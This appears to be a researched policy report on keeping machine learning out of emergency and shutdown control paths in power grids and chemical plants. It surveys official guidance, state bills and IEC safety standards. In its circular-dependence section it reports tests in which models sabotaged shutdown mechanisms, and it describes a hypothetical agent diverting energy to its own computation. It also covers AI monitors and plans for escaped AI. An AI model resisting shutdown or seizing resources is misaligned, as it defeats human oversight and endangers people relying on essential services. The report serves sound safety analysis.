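# Keeping AI Out of Emergency and Shutdown Controls: Proposals, Existing Rules and Their Enforceability

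## What are shutdown-critical control paths, and why keep AI out of them?

A control path is everything that connects a decision to its physical effect: the people who decide, the telephone or data link that carries their order, the software that handles it, the controllers and switches that act on it, and the equipment's power supply. A control path is shutdown-critical if people need it to stop a plant or an AI system safely, or to restore an essential service afterwards. Stopping a chemical reactor in an emergency, opening a circuit breaker and restarting a power grid after a total blackout (a "black start") all depend on such paths. Most of the equipment in these paths is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.

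Operators of this equipment have begun to add machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support systems that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. Advisory AI of this kind leaves the action to a person, while closed-loop AI sends commands directly to the equipment. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, October 2024) found no explicit example of generative AI in OT and only limited use of older kinds of machine learning, although operators were considering AI for real-time control of energy infrastructure with a human in the loop. These findings are two years old and rest on government reports that often left the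 type of AI unclear.

People who want to keep AI out of shutdown-critical paths want an AI-free path, one that works with no machine-learned component running anywhere in it. The definition is limited to machine learning because a wider one would exclude nearly all automation. In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, count even ladder logic (the simple if-then routines in factory controllers) as a non-learning kind of AI. The definition also doesn't cover AI that an engineer used earlier to write a controller's code, which raises a separate problem.

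### Two things called shutdown

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law governs the stopping of machines from escalators to AI, calls the proper procedure a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators and engineered protections bring the plant to a defined safe state in a set order. The automatic part is the safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that acts when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, loss of power or signal by itself moves the process towards the safe state.

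Switching off an AI system has no settled meaning. For an AI agent, which uses software tools as well as producing text, Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors those servers use, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these, and stopping one may leave work running at another. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, mostly addresses the software end of that list. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, to end or suspend users' access, and to shut the system down.

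Other papers discuss stopping AI through the physical infrastructure it depends on. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes attacking what an AI system that has escaped human control needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and, at the extreme, electric power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly simple while the AI stays inside data centres. If the AI has spread further, the paper mentions cutting off parts of the power grid as a possible last resort, but doubts whether this would be feasible.

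The two kinds of shutdown overlap when people stop an AI system by cutting its power, because they are operating physical equipment and must do so safely and in a way they can later reverse. Both kinds therefore need control paths that work when needed.

AI is already part of some control paths for stopping AI. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, a comparable monitor at Anthropic missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. These monitors detect trouble but don't carry out the shutdown, so a person who learns of the trouble another way can still act. But OpenAI's stated goal for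 severe cases is fully autonomous shutdown, in which AI would also carry out the stop.

### The circular-dependence argument

If AI runs the equipment that people would use to switch AI off, switching it off may disable that equipment or the means of recovering afterward. The argument has six steps, most of which rest on facts that someone could check at a given site.

1. **Stopping some AI systems takes physical action.** Someone must cut the power to a data centre, or the network links out of it. Whether a particular system requires this depends on where it runs and who can still revoke its access, which its developer and hosts can find out.
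2. **The action runs through a control path.** Operators, communications, control software, controllers and a power supply all have to work. Wiring diagrams and written procedures show which ones.
3. **AI runs some of these links, or the links fail without it.** An inventory shows where AI runs. To learn whether a link fails without it, someone has to disconnect the AI and watch.
4. **The order to stop then has to pass through the AI, or it removes something that its own execution needs.** This follows only if the AI in the path and the AI that must stop are the same, or share a model, a provider, a cloud or a network. Contracts and network maps can reveal such overlaps.
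5. **Recovery has the same weakness.** Operators who restore power or water also need communications, software and controllers, and they need them while the AI is still off.
6. **So a society that wants to be able to switch AI off should keep at least one path for stopping, and one for restoring, that works without AI.** This is a judgement about which risks are worth paying to avoid, and no inspection can settle it.

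The argument is easiest to attack on the condition of overlap. A small classifier inside a pump controller is separate from a language model in a distant data centre, so an order to shut down the language model leaves the classifier running. A wholly AI-free path may therefore be unnecessary when only one model is misbehaving. For that case, *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes a less demanding remedy, which is to shut down the dangerous model and temporarily switch its users to a weaker, safer one. This works only while the weaker model still has servers, a network and electricity, so it offers little if the authorities have had to cut those.

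Overlap can also arise by accident. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public one did not return worldwide until 1 July. A utility whose emergency procedure relied on that model would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks over a dispute the utility had no part in.

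An ordinary outage is enough to make the circular dependence a problem, even if the AI doesn't resist shutdown. Resistance would make matters worse, but the evidence for it is mixed. Perez cites controlled tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour studied.

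Restoring service deserves as much attention as stopping the AI. *The Law of Stop* describes a hypothetical AI agent that allocates energy and diverts it to its own computation, which takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to return to capacity. The outcome then depends on the fallback, the mode a service switches to once its AI is gone. The fallback can be conventional automation, manual control or a safe stop.

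Without a fallback, people may refuse to switch the AI off. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay prompted by a question from British foreign-policy officials, lists dependence among six properties that make a system hard to unplug. Removing such a system damages other things of value, so the people who benefit from them have a reason to oppose its removal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also note that dependence can make AI hard to stop even where stopping is technically possible, and that tested fallbacks make stopping it less harmful. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order an infrastructure shutdown in time if they know the harm is manageable. These are arguments about incentives, not measurements, but they give a reason to think that even an unused backup could change what a government is able to do.

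AI may also be unreliable in emergencies, which is a reason for caution even if nobody ever wants to switch it off. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems built to handle statistically familiar uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and with crises that go beyond their training assumptions. Emergency controls operate in those conditions. However, the paper favours limits on autonomy that vary with the task and the risk rather than a general exclusion.

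### From an order to an open breaker

Suppose a government orders a utility to cut the power to a data centre, and the quickest way is to open a circuit breaker at the substation that feeds it. The order reaches the utility's control room by telephone. An operator confirms who is calling, finds the breaker on a screen and selects "open". The control-room software, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sends the command over a data network to the substation. A controller there checks the command and closes a contact, which lets current flow from the substation's battery through a coil in the breaker. The coil releases a latch, and a spring drives the breaker's contacts apart.

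A typical high-voltage breaker needs battery power to open, unlike a fail-safe safety instrumented system (SIS), which acts without power. If the battery is dead, a remote command won't open the breaker, so the battery is also part of the shutdown-critical control path, though it is easy to overlook.

Machine learning could be used at almost every point in this chain, though not in the coil, latch or spring, which cannot run a model. A voice system could screen the call. In the control room, a model could recommend which breaker to open or decide which alarms the operator sees. A learned security monitor on the data network could block the command as abnormal, which it would be in such an emergency. The substation controller could run a small model, and another could manage the charging of the battery.

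These positions differ greatly in importance. A model that only predicts when the battery will need replacing can go offline during the emergency without preventing the breaker from opening, but if a model that has to approve the command goes offline, the breaker may stay closed. An inventory that only counts AI components would not show this difference.

Engineers commonly sort such equipment with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial network into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. The AI uses below are examples from CISA and ASD's ACSC.

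| Level | Typical equipment | In the breaker example | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The breaker and its position sensor | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | The substation controller | A small pre-trained model that detects anomalies or helps maintain a safe state |
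| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | The software that sends the command | Spotting early signs of equipment faults and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of operating data, production management | Records of the breaker's past operation | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Work orders and staff accounts | Language models and agents that streamline business processes |

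The Level 0 example involves only data for a model, with no model running. Language models mostly belong to the business levels, but the predictive models at Level 1 can help to maintain a known safe state, which is close to a shutdown function. A path can also come to depend on a higher level without anyone intending it. If the operator signs in to the SCADA screen through a company account server at Level 4, opening the breaker depends on Level 4. The telephone call, the operator and the battery have no obvious level, so the Purdue model cannot replace tracing the path.

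### Four properties of a control path

A technician could bypass most of this chain by driving to the substation and tripping the breaker at its cabinet. That route is a manual backup, but a control path that can be operated by hand is not necessarily free of AI, independent of the system that AI runs, or regularly tested. Having any one of these four properties does not guarantee the others.

A conventional controller with no learned component can still fail together with an AI-run system if an AI optimiser supplies its settings, or if the two share a network switch or a battery. Engineers call this common-cause failure: one fault disables two layers of protection that were assumed to fail independently. An attacker can cause such a fault. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers. Perez notes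 that they found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

A backup system can be independent of the main system and still rely on AI. A protection unit from another manufacturer, with its own sensors and battery, may contain its own classifier. The unit would keep working if the main AI system were lost, but an order to switch off all machine learning would disable it too. The two systems' models may also misclassify the same unusual event if they learned from similar data.

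A manual override lets a person take control from an automatic system or stop it, but many overrides are on-screen buttons whose signals pass through the same software the operator is trying to overrule. A lever at the circuit breaker avoids this, provided that someone can get there, open the door and identify the right cabinet. Some effective AI-free protection has to be automatic. For example, a relay that detects a short circuit trips the breaker within a fraction of a second, which is faster than a person could act.

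Only testing shows whether these backups still work. A utility may own a lever, a separate battery and a conventional controller without knowing that the battery has failed, or that the last person who had practised the procedure has retired. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay about chemical plants, raises the same concern that it is less clear whether anyone can still run the equipment that remains.

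A test meant to show that the controls work without AI also has to be run with the AI switched off. A drill with the AI running in the background can show that staff know the controls, but an AI-run path could pass such a drill every month for years and still fail the first time someone switched the AI off.

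## Who has called for AI-free emergency controls, and how far does each proposal go?

Hardly anyone has asked for an AI-free path by name. Government agencies, equipment suppliers, legislators and AI-safety researchers have made proposals that come close, but most would exclude only one kind of AI, or would let AI run the equipment if something else can take over. The table orders the proposals by how much AI each would remove.

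| Demand | What an operator would have to do | Where AI could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Outright exclusion | Keep AI out of whatever equipment or decisions the rule names | Outside the rule's scope |
| A separate non-AI safety layer | Maintain a protective system without AI that can stop the process whatever the AI does | Ordinary control of the process |
| AI limited to advice | Have a person approve or carry out every action | The screens, alarms and recommendations that this person relies on |
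| A guaranteed fallback | Keep a working way to run or stop the plant without AI | Everywhere, until the fallback takes over |
| A right to disable AI features | Secure a switch, or a contract term, for turning the AI off | Everywhere, with nothing necessarily ready to replace it |

Removing more AI does not always give more protection. A separate safety layer can stop a chemical reactor but cannot restart it. A water company's customers need the supply to continue, so they may gain more from a well-rehearsed fallback. A ban may also apply to very few operators.

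### Outright exclusion

The broadest exclusion came from California's Senate Bill 833. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), the bill's first version declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. This was a statement about future legislation, so it would not have placed a duty on anyone by itself. The ban it described did not distinguish emergency controls from other uses, so it would have covered an AI system that scheduled a pump's maintenance as well as one that shut the pump down in an emergency. By July 2025 Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, had dropped the ban in favour of human approval.

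*Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, the AI-safety post that proposes switching users to a weaker model in an emergency, also suggests a rule that would bar generally intelligent AI from critical infrastructure. The rule would allow only narrow systems proven not to be misaligned (that is, not to pursue goals their makers did not intend). The post presents this as a direction for research, and the rule would still allow a narrow learned model in an emergency path if that proof existed. Some people argue that AI agents should never control the bulk grid.

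The exclusion with the most official backing covers only safety decisions made by AI such as large language models (LLMs). CISA and ASD's ACSC write in *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in OT*, joint guidance dated 3 December 2025, that such AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments. The US National Security Agency and FBI also signed the guidance, as did the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. By safety, the agencies mean physical safety, such as keeping a dam or a chemical process from harming people. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can give operators plausible but false information.

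The warning about LLMs appears in a table of risks rather than among the recommended measures. The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements and does not change existing legal duties. If an operator ignored the warning and an accident followed, an investigator might well still ask about it. BP, five technology companies (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the document.

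Equipment suppliers have proposed a similar limit in more detail. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a working group that the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for automation engineers, helped set up. The group supported research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards. Its participants came from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and other suppliers, and from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing is not an official ISA position.

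The group wanted a "bright line" beyond which no generative AI (AI that produces text or images, including LLMs) would act by itself. It sorted systems by how critical they are, using categories that US nuclear and grid regulators already apply.

| Criticality | Examples | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Safety-related systems at nuclear plants; high-impact grid computer systems | May guide the operator, who decides | May take control in place of the operator |
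| Middle | Systems important to nuclear safety; medium-impact grid computer systems | May suggest specific actions, and the operator decides | May act autonomously |
| Lowest | The rest of a nuclear plant; low-impact grid computer systems | May take limited autonomous actions | May act with full autonomy |

The group bases its argument on determinism. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it and rely on the result. A generative model may give different outputs for the same input, and it is far too complex for present methods of proving how software will behave. Other machine-learning algorithms can be deterministic, and the group believes that engineers can mostly verify them.

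This is a weak basis for admitting machine learning to the most critical systems. A deterministic model behaves repeatably but can still be wrong. If it mistakes a rare fault for normal operation, it will make the same mistake every time it meets that fault, and testing will reveal the error only if the tests include that case. The briefing also describes machine-learning algorithms that keep learning and adjusting as they run, and a test passed before such a change does not cover the changed algorithm.

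The suppliers are not entirely consistent either. In discussing nuclear plants, they say regulators should restrict AI that supports or controls any safety-related application, without exempting machine learning. Yet their table allows machine learning to control those same applications. The table is more specific, and it suits the suppliers, most of which, according to the briefing, have begun to offer AI in their products. An operator could comply fully with the bright line and still have no AI-free path.

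### A separate safety layer without AI

AI can run a plant's ordinary operations alongside a protective system that works without AI, such as a conventional safety instrumented system (SIS). The protective system needs no information about the AI's goals.

The ISA working group describes a precedent from before the AI boom. When digital controllers replaced analogue circuits in critical systems, their software became too large for engineers to prove that it would do only what they intended. Some put the practical limit for such proof at about 20,000 lines of code. For certain systems where failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers therefore wrapped the complex controller in a simple logic device that they could test fully. This device kept the controller within set bounds.

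The same arrangement would suit AI, whose behaviour is even harder to prove. But the working group doesn't require it, and lists advanced SISs among the places where machine learning may act autonomously at the highest level of criticality. Machine learning could then be used in both the controller and the layer meant to catch the controller's mistakes, which raises the risk of a common-cause failure.

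Practice in the chemical industry has been more conservative, at least in the cases that companies have published. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 35-day field test in which the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a learning system control part of a plant while separate safety systems still handled emergency trips. The essay treats this separation as existing practice and adds further demands.

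In the AI-safety literature, Gruetzemacher comes closest to asking for AI-free emergency controls. He proposes that all large-scale energy generation and distribution should have a rapid physical shutdown that stays under human control and that nobody could bypass by cyber means alone. Restarting the equipment would require two people to authenticate themselves physically. He intends the measure for the extreme case in which a highly capable AI system has escaped human control.

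Gruetzemacher's example requirement would make operators install or keep a switch that works even when every computer network is in hostile hands. In most cases this would rule out AI in practice, because a mechanical switch runs no software, but the wording addresses hacking rather than the presence of a learned component. Gruetzemacher presents the requirement as one that engineers would need to make more precise. The rule on restarting, for instance, requires two authorised people, who might be hard to bring to every site during the blackout that the shutdown had caused.

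Gruetzemacher also wants automatic "circuit breakers" for AI incidents, meaning any intervention set up in advance to disconnect a system that is moving too fast for people to follow. If the mechanism is compromised, it should disconnect the system by default. This is sensible for a data centre, where a false alarm interrupts computing, but a false alarm that shut down a national power supply could kill people. He accepts that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down infrastructure on that scale, and would rely instead on deliberate decisions by political leaders.

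Other plans for responding to a loss of control over AI focus on organisation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the RAND research institute, calls for comprehensive emergency protocols. Gruetzemacher describes it as a framework for organisational readiness and coordination between the many parties involved. He calls *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) the most thorough and specific plan to date, and borrows its idea of classifying incidents. The playbook aims to give policymakers tools for preparing now.

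RAND also ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency," in which AI had taken control of robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber events, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. Resilient infrastructure could include controls without AI, but it could equally mean spare transformers or better network security.

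Some of these researchers would use AI to stop rogue AI. Gruetzemacher includes "countermeasure AI" among the mildest responses to a hostile system, and discusses a RAND proposal for a hunter-killer program that would track down and delete it. OpenAI's goal of fully autonomous shutdown, which Axios reported in September 2026, is similar. Such tools might work faster than people, but they cannot be the only way to stop AI if the order is to stop all of it.

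### AI that only advises

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to limit active control by AI when no person takes part in the decision. They cite safety and delay, and warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The trade publication CyberScoop summed up the agencies' guidance as AI acting as an advisor rather than a controller, which goes further than the guidance does. The agencies use the word "limit", which is weaker than "forbid". They also advise operators whose AI is actively changing the control logic to add points at which a person can intervene, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. An operator could follow the guidance and still have AI running a pump from minute to minute.

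Following the agencies' advice on data flows would more firmly limit AI to an advisory role. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Where data must reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer. For example, a substation could send a circuit breaker's readings to a model in an office. If the model predicts that the breaker is about to fail, an engineer decides whether to act on its recommendation through the ordinary controls. Neither the model nor someone who had hacked it could use the one-way link to send a command to the breaker. This arrangement suits only advisory AI, since closed-loop AI has to send commands back to the equipment.

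The July 2025 version of California's later bill, SB 833, would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out. But if an agency's own oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025).

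That exception would have removed much of the protection. Waiting for approval is most disruptive where AI acts fastest, which is also where a person has the least chance of correcting it afterwards. The duty also applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered an investor-owned power company. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0. The technology industry objected mainly to a separate incident-reporting scheme, which McNerney agreed to drop, but an Assembly committee still held the bill on 13 August 2026.

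Human approval can also fail when everyone follows the rule. In an invented case in the ISA briefing, a grid operator sets the maximum load for an electric-vehicle charging station. An AI assistant recommends a limit based on a machine-learning forecast, and the operator accepts it. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw more power than the line can supply, and the line disconnects. The briefing's remedy is a conventional software check against live grid data. The case raises a problem for the working group's own proposal, because the faulty component is the kind of machine learning that its bright line would allow, and the operator does not catch the error.

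The same document describes how an advisory rule could weaken over time. Operators start using AI tools, come to depend on them, and eventually let them operate the grid's breakers because the tools are faster and make fewer mistakes. This can happen without anyone deciding on principle to abandon human control. If operators' skills fade in the meantime, returning to human control becomes harder.

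### A guaranteed fallback

A fallback requirement allows AI to run the plant, provided that another form of control can take over when the AI stops. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They say operators should set thresholds at which equipment defaults to a non-AI system, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit, and that emergency procedures should include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. At a pumping station, for example, a conventional controller could take over whenever an AI optimiser let the pressure leave a fixed range.

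Whether this fallback is free of AI depends on how the threshold is monitored. A fixed pressure limit needs no learned model, but the agencies expect that as operators gain experience, they can move their software thresholds from fixed limits to anomaly detection, which would catch more sophisticated faults. If a learned model detects the anomalies, the switch away from AI would itself depend on AI. The guidance also sets no time limit for switching to the fallback and no minimum period for which the plant must be able to run on it.

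*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* fills in those details for a petrochemical plant. Its author asks whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week, and wants a demonstration rather than an assurance. The proposal would oblige a plant to do the following:

- **Define the triggers.** The plant would reduce the AI to advice or switch it off if sensor data failed, if the AI's actions made the process oscillate, if conditions approached the limits at which the safety system trips, or if a confirmed leak occurred. Staff could also act on suspicion, for example when the AI's recommendations conflicted with what they could see for themselves.
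- **Name who decides.** The operator at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for the AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off and whether to shut the unit down. Cybersecurity staff would investigate, but could not veto an urgent safety decision.
- **Set and test a time limit.** The plant might, for instance, have to show in a simulation or controlled drill that staff could hold the unit stable without AI within 30 minutes.
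- **Bring the AI back in stages.** Engineers would first find the cause of the failure and check the data and models. The AI would then return as an adviser only, while people ran the unit and compared its recommendations with their own judgement.

Under the proposal, plants would also record how often staff make errors without AI and what share of staff have taken part in a drill with the AI off. In such a drill, staff would still have tools such as the ordinary control screens, hardwired alarms, emergency stops and written procedures. They would lose the AI's suggested settings and its sorting of alarms, so they would face a longer and noisier list of warnings when they took over.

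To show what a drill might reveal, the essay describes an explicitly hypothetical tabletop exercise on a distillation column that AI has helped to run for three years. The participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes and find that it could take considerably longer. One junior operator realises that they have only seen the column run without the optimiser in training slides. The example illustrates what a plant should measure, but the delay is invented and is not evidence of how real plants would perform.

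The proposal is stricter than the official guidance, and it is the only one here that sets a test a plant could visibly fail. It was written for a failure at one site, though, and an order to switch AI off would require more, because moving the AI to an advisory role would satisfy the essay's triggers but not the order. Three days is also much shorter than the nearly three weeks for which Anthropic's public model was unavailable worldwide in June 2026. And a plant could pass while its electricity supplier and telephone network went on using AI, so passing would be weak evidence of how it would fare in a wider shutdown. When a reader asked about the costs and benefits of such drills, the author replied that they would probably vary by sector.

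### A right to disable AI features

The weakest demand matters because equipment that an operator bought for another purpose can contain AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to negotiate contracts that require the vendor to disclose AI features and let the operator control when certain features are on or off. They also advise operators to ask whether the product can run on their own premises without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

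A utility with such a contract could comply with an order to switch the AI features off, but it might not be able to maintain service afterwards if it has no replacement controller. It also needs bargaining power to get the contract. The ISA working group points out that US infrastructure regulators' rules typically bind the owners and operators of equipment, not its suppliers. A small water company may therefore have to take the product as the vendor sells it.

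### From a duty to disable AI to a duty to write a policy

Montana came close to requiring both an off switch and a fallback. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was mainly a "right to compute" bill, intended to protect people's use of computing from government restrictions. As introduced, it also covered any critical infrastructure facility controlled wholly or partly by AI. The organisation using the AI would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have had to maintain a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review and test that plan every year.

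This bill came closest of the legislative texts to an AI-free path. It defined AI as systems based on machine learning, and it required a tested way to continue operating as well as a way to stop. However, the facility only had to manage without "the" AI system in control, so a second AI system could apparently have served as the backup.

The legislature then removed these duties. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes an amendment that took out the requirement to be able to disable the AI and left only a risk management policy. The enacted text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the organisation to develop a reasonable policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards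 and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply, so an operator can obey the law without testing whether the facility works with the AI off.

Similar texts have followed the weaker version. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for American states, places no shutdown or fallback duty on operators. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 392*, as reported by a House committee, would require a risk management policy but exempts AI that can only carry out decisions a person has already made, as well as tools used only for cybersecurity. In the example of a utility cutting power to a data centre, these exemptions could cover both a model that relays the operator's command to the breaker and a learned security monitor that might block that command.

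Both texts would also require any state agency that wanted to go further to show that its restriction on the use of AI was narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The Ohio bill counts the continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure as such an interest, so a well-argued rule for emergency controls might meet that test, though a general ban would be harder to defend.

National guidance issued in 2026 still assumes that operators will adopt AI. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) identifies it as the five countries' first guidance specifically on AI agents. In its announcement, CISA named the risks that agents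 could gain excessive access, behave in unforeseen ways and leave nobody clearly accountable.

NIST is preparing guidance specifically for infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), published in April, predicts that critical infrastructure will rely increasingly on AI, including in OT, and outlines a profile for making that AI trustworthy. NIST says the profile will direct operators towards risk management practices to consider. It could still carry some legal weight, because Montana's law and Ohio's bill both refer to the NIST framework that the profile is meant to supplement. If NIST recommended a tested fallback without AI, operators in Montana might have to take account of it in the policies that replaced the original duty.

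## Do industrial safety standards already keep machine learning out of emergency shutdown systems?

They largely do, although not through an outright ban. Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites usually build their safety instrumented systems (SISs) to two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Manufacturers of safety equipment in many industries use IEC 61508, and plant owners use IEC 61511 to assemble that equipment into a system. IEC 61508 advises against AI in most safety functions and calls for evidence that the developer of a trained model can rarely supply. But neither standard prevents a company from using AI in the same plant's ordinary controls.

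The standards are also not laws in themselves. IEC calls its publications recommendations in the foreword to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new software part of IEC 61508. The standards become binding when a regulator or customer requires them. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that companies may lose access to a market or have to stop operating if they cannot show the authorities that their systems are safe and compliant.

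### Four layers between a fault and an accident

A heated pressure vessel might normally run at 10 bar (the pressures here are invented). The process control system continually reads the pressure and adjusts the heating to keep the vessel at 10 bar. If the pressure climbs to 12 bar, an alarm sounds, and an operator has a few minutes to find the cause and cut the heat. If that fails and the pressure reaches 14 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) automatically closes a shutdown valve on the heating supply. At 16 bar, the pressure overcomes the spring in a relief valve, which opens and vents the vessel.

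Machine learning could run in any of these layers except the last, the spring-loaded relief valve. That valve protects only against overpressure, and it does so by releasing some of the contents, so engineers want the SIS to act first. The two IEC standards mainly govern the SIS.

### What an integrity level promises

A SIS carries out one or more safety functions, such as "close the heating valve at 14 bar". Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much it must reduce the risk. For a function that is needed less than once a year on average, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when needed.

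The last column of the table shows how the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, rates AI techniques, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the engineering blog of the chip maker Analog Devices.

| Level | Average PFD | Failures on demand | Rating of AI techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | Neither recommended nor advised against |
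| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Not recommended |

A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, while many railway signalling functions meet it. For functions that work continuously or that a plant needs more often than once a year, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

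Besides limiting the probability of failure on demand (PFD), each level sets rules for how engineers specify, write and check the software, because a calculated PFD does not capture every design mistake. A worn valve fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar valves. A design mistake (a "systematic fault" in the standards) produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return. A trained model's errors are mostly systematic, so a low PFD for the hardware is not evidence that the model will make the right decision.

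### Why the layers have to be separate

IEC 61511 calls for a plant to keep its safety instrumented system (SIS) separate enough from process control that a control fault cannot compromise the SIS. Otherwise, the company has to design the control system to the safety standard too. If the failure of a single sensor could both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, the two systems may share the sensor only after an analysis has shown that the risk is acceptable. IEC 61508 likewise treats a control system as safety-related if it is not independent of the safety system.

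The process standard also limits how many times a company can count the same control system as protection. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, a company may claim one layer of risk reduction inside the control system if a fault in that system starts the hazardous event, and two if something else does. Some equipment rules are stricter. A clause on protective systems for industrial furnaces, available through the Czech database nlfnorm.cz, requires their sensors to be independent of process control and allows the two systems to exchange information only if this cannot compromise safety.

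A short calculation shows why engineers care so much about this. Suppose the vessel's control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the SIS fails on 0.005 of demands. Leave out the alarm and the relief valve. If the two systems fail independently, the accident rate is the rate of control failures multiplied by the PFD:

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years.

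Now suppose that 5% of control failures also defeat the SIS. Each of those leads to an accident, while the other 95% meet a SIS in its usual condition:

(0.1 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.005) = 0.005 + 0.000475, or about 0.0055 accidents a year.

That is one accident in about 180 years, eleven times the previous rate. The SIS may still carry its SIL 2 certificate, but the plant's protection now fails on about 5.5% of demands, which is only SIL 1. Cutting the SIS's own PFD tenfold, to 0.0005, would lower the accident rate only from about 0.0055 to 0.0050 a year, whereas cutting the shared failures from 5% to 0.5% would lower it to about 0.0010.

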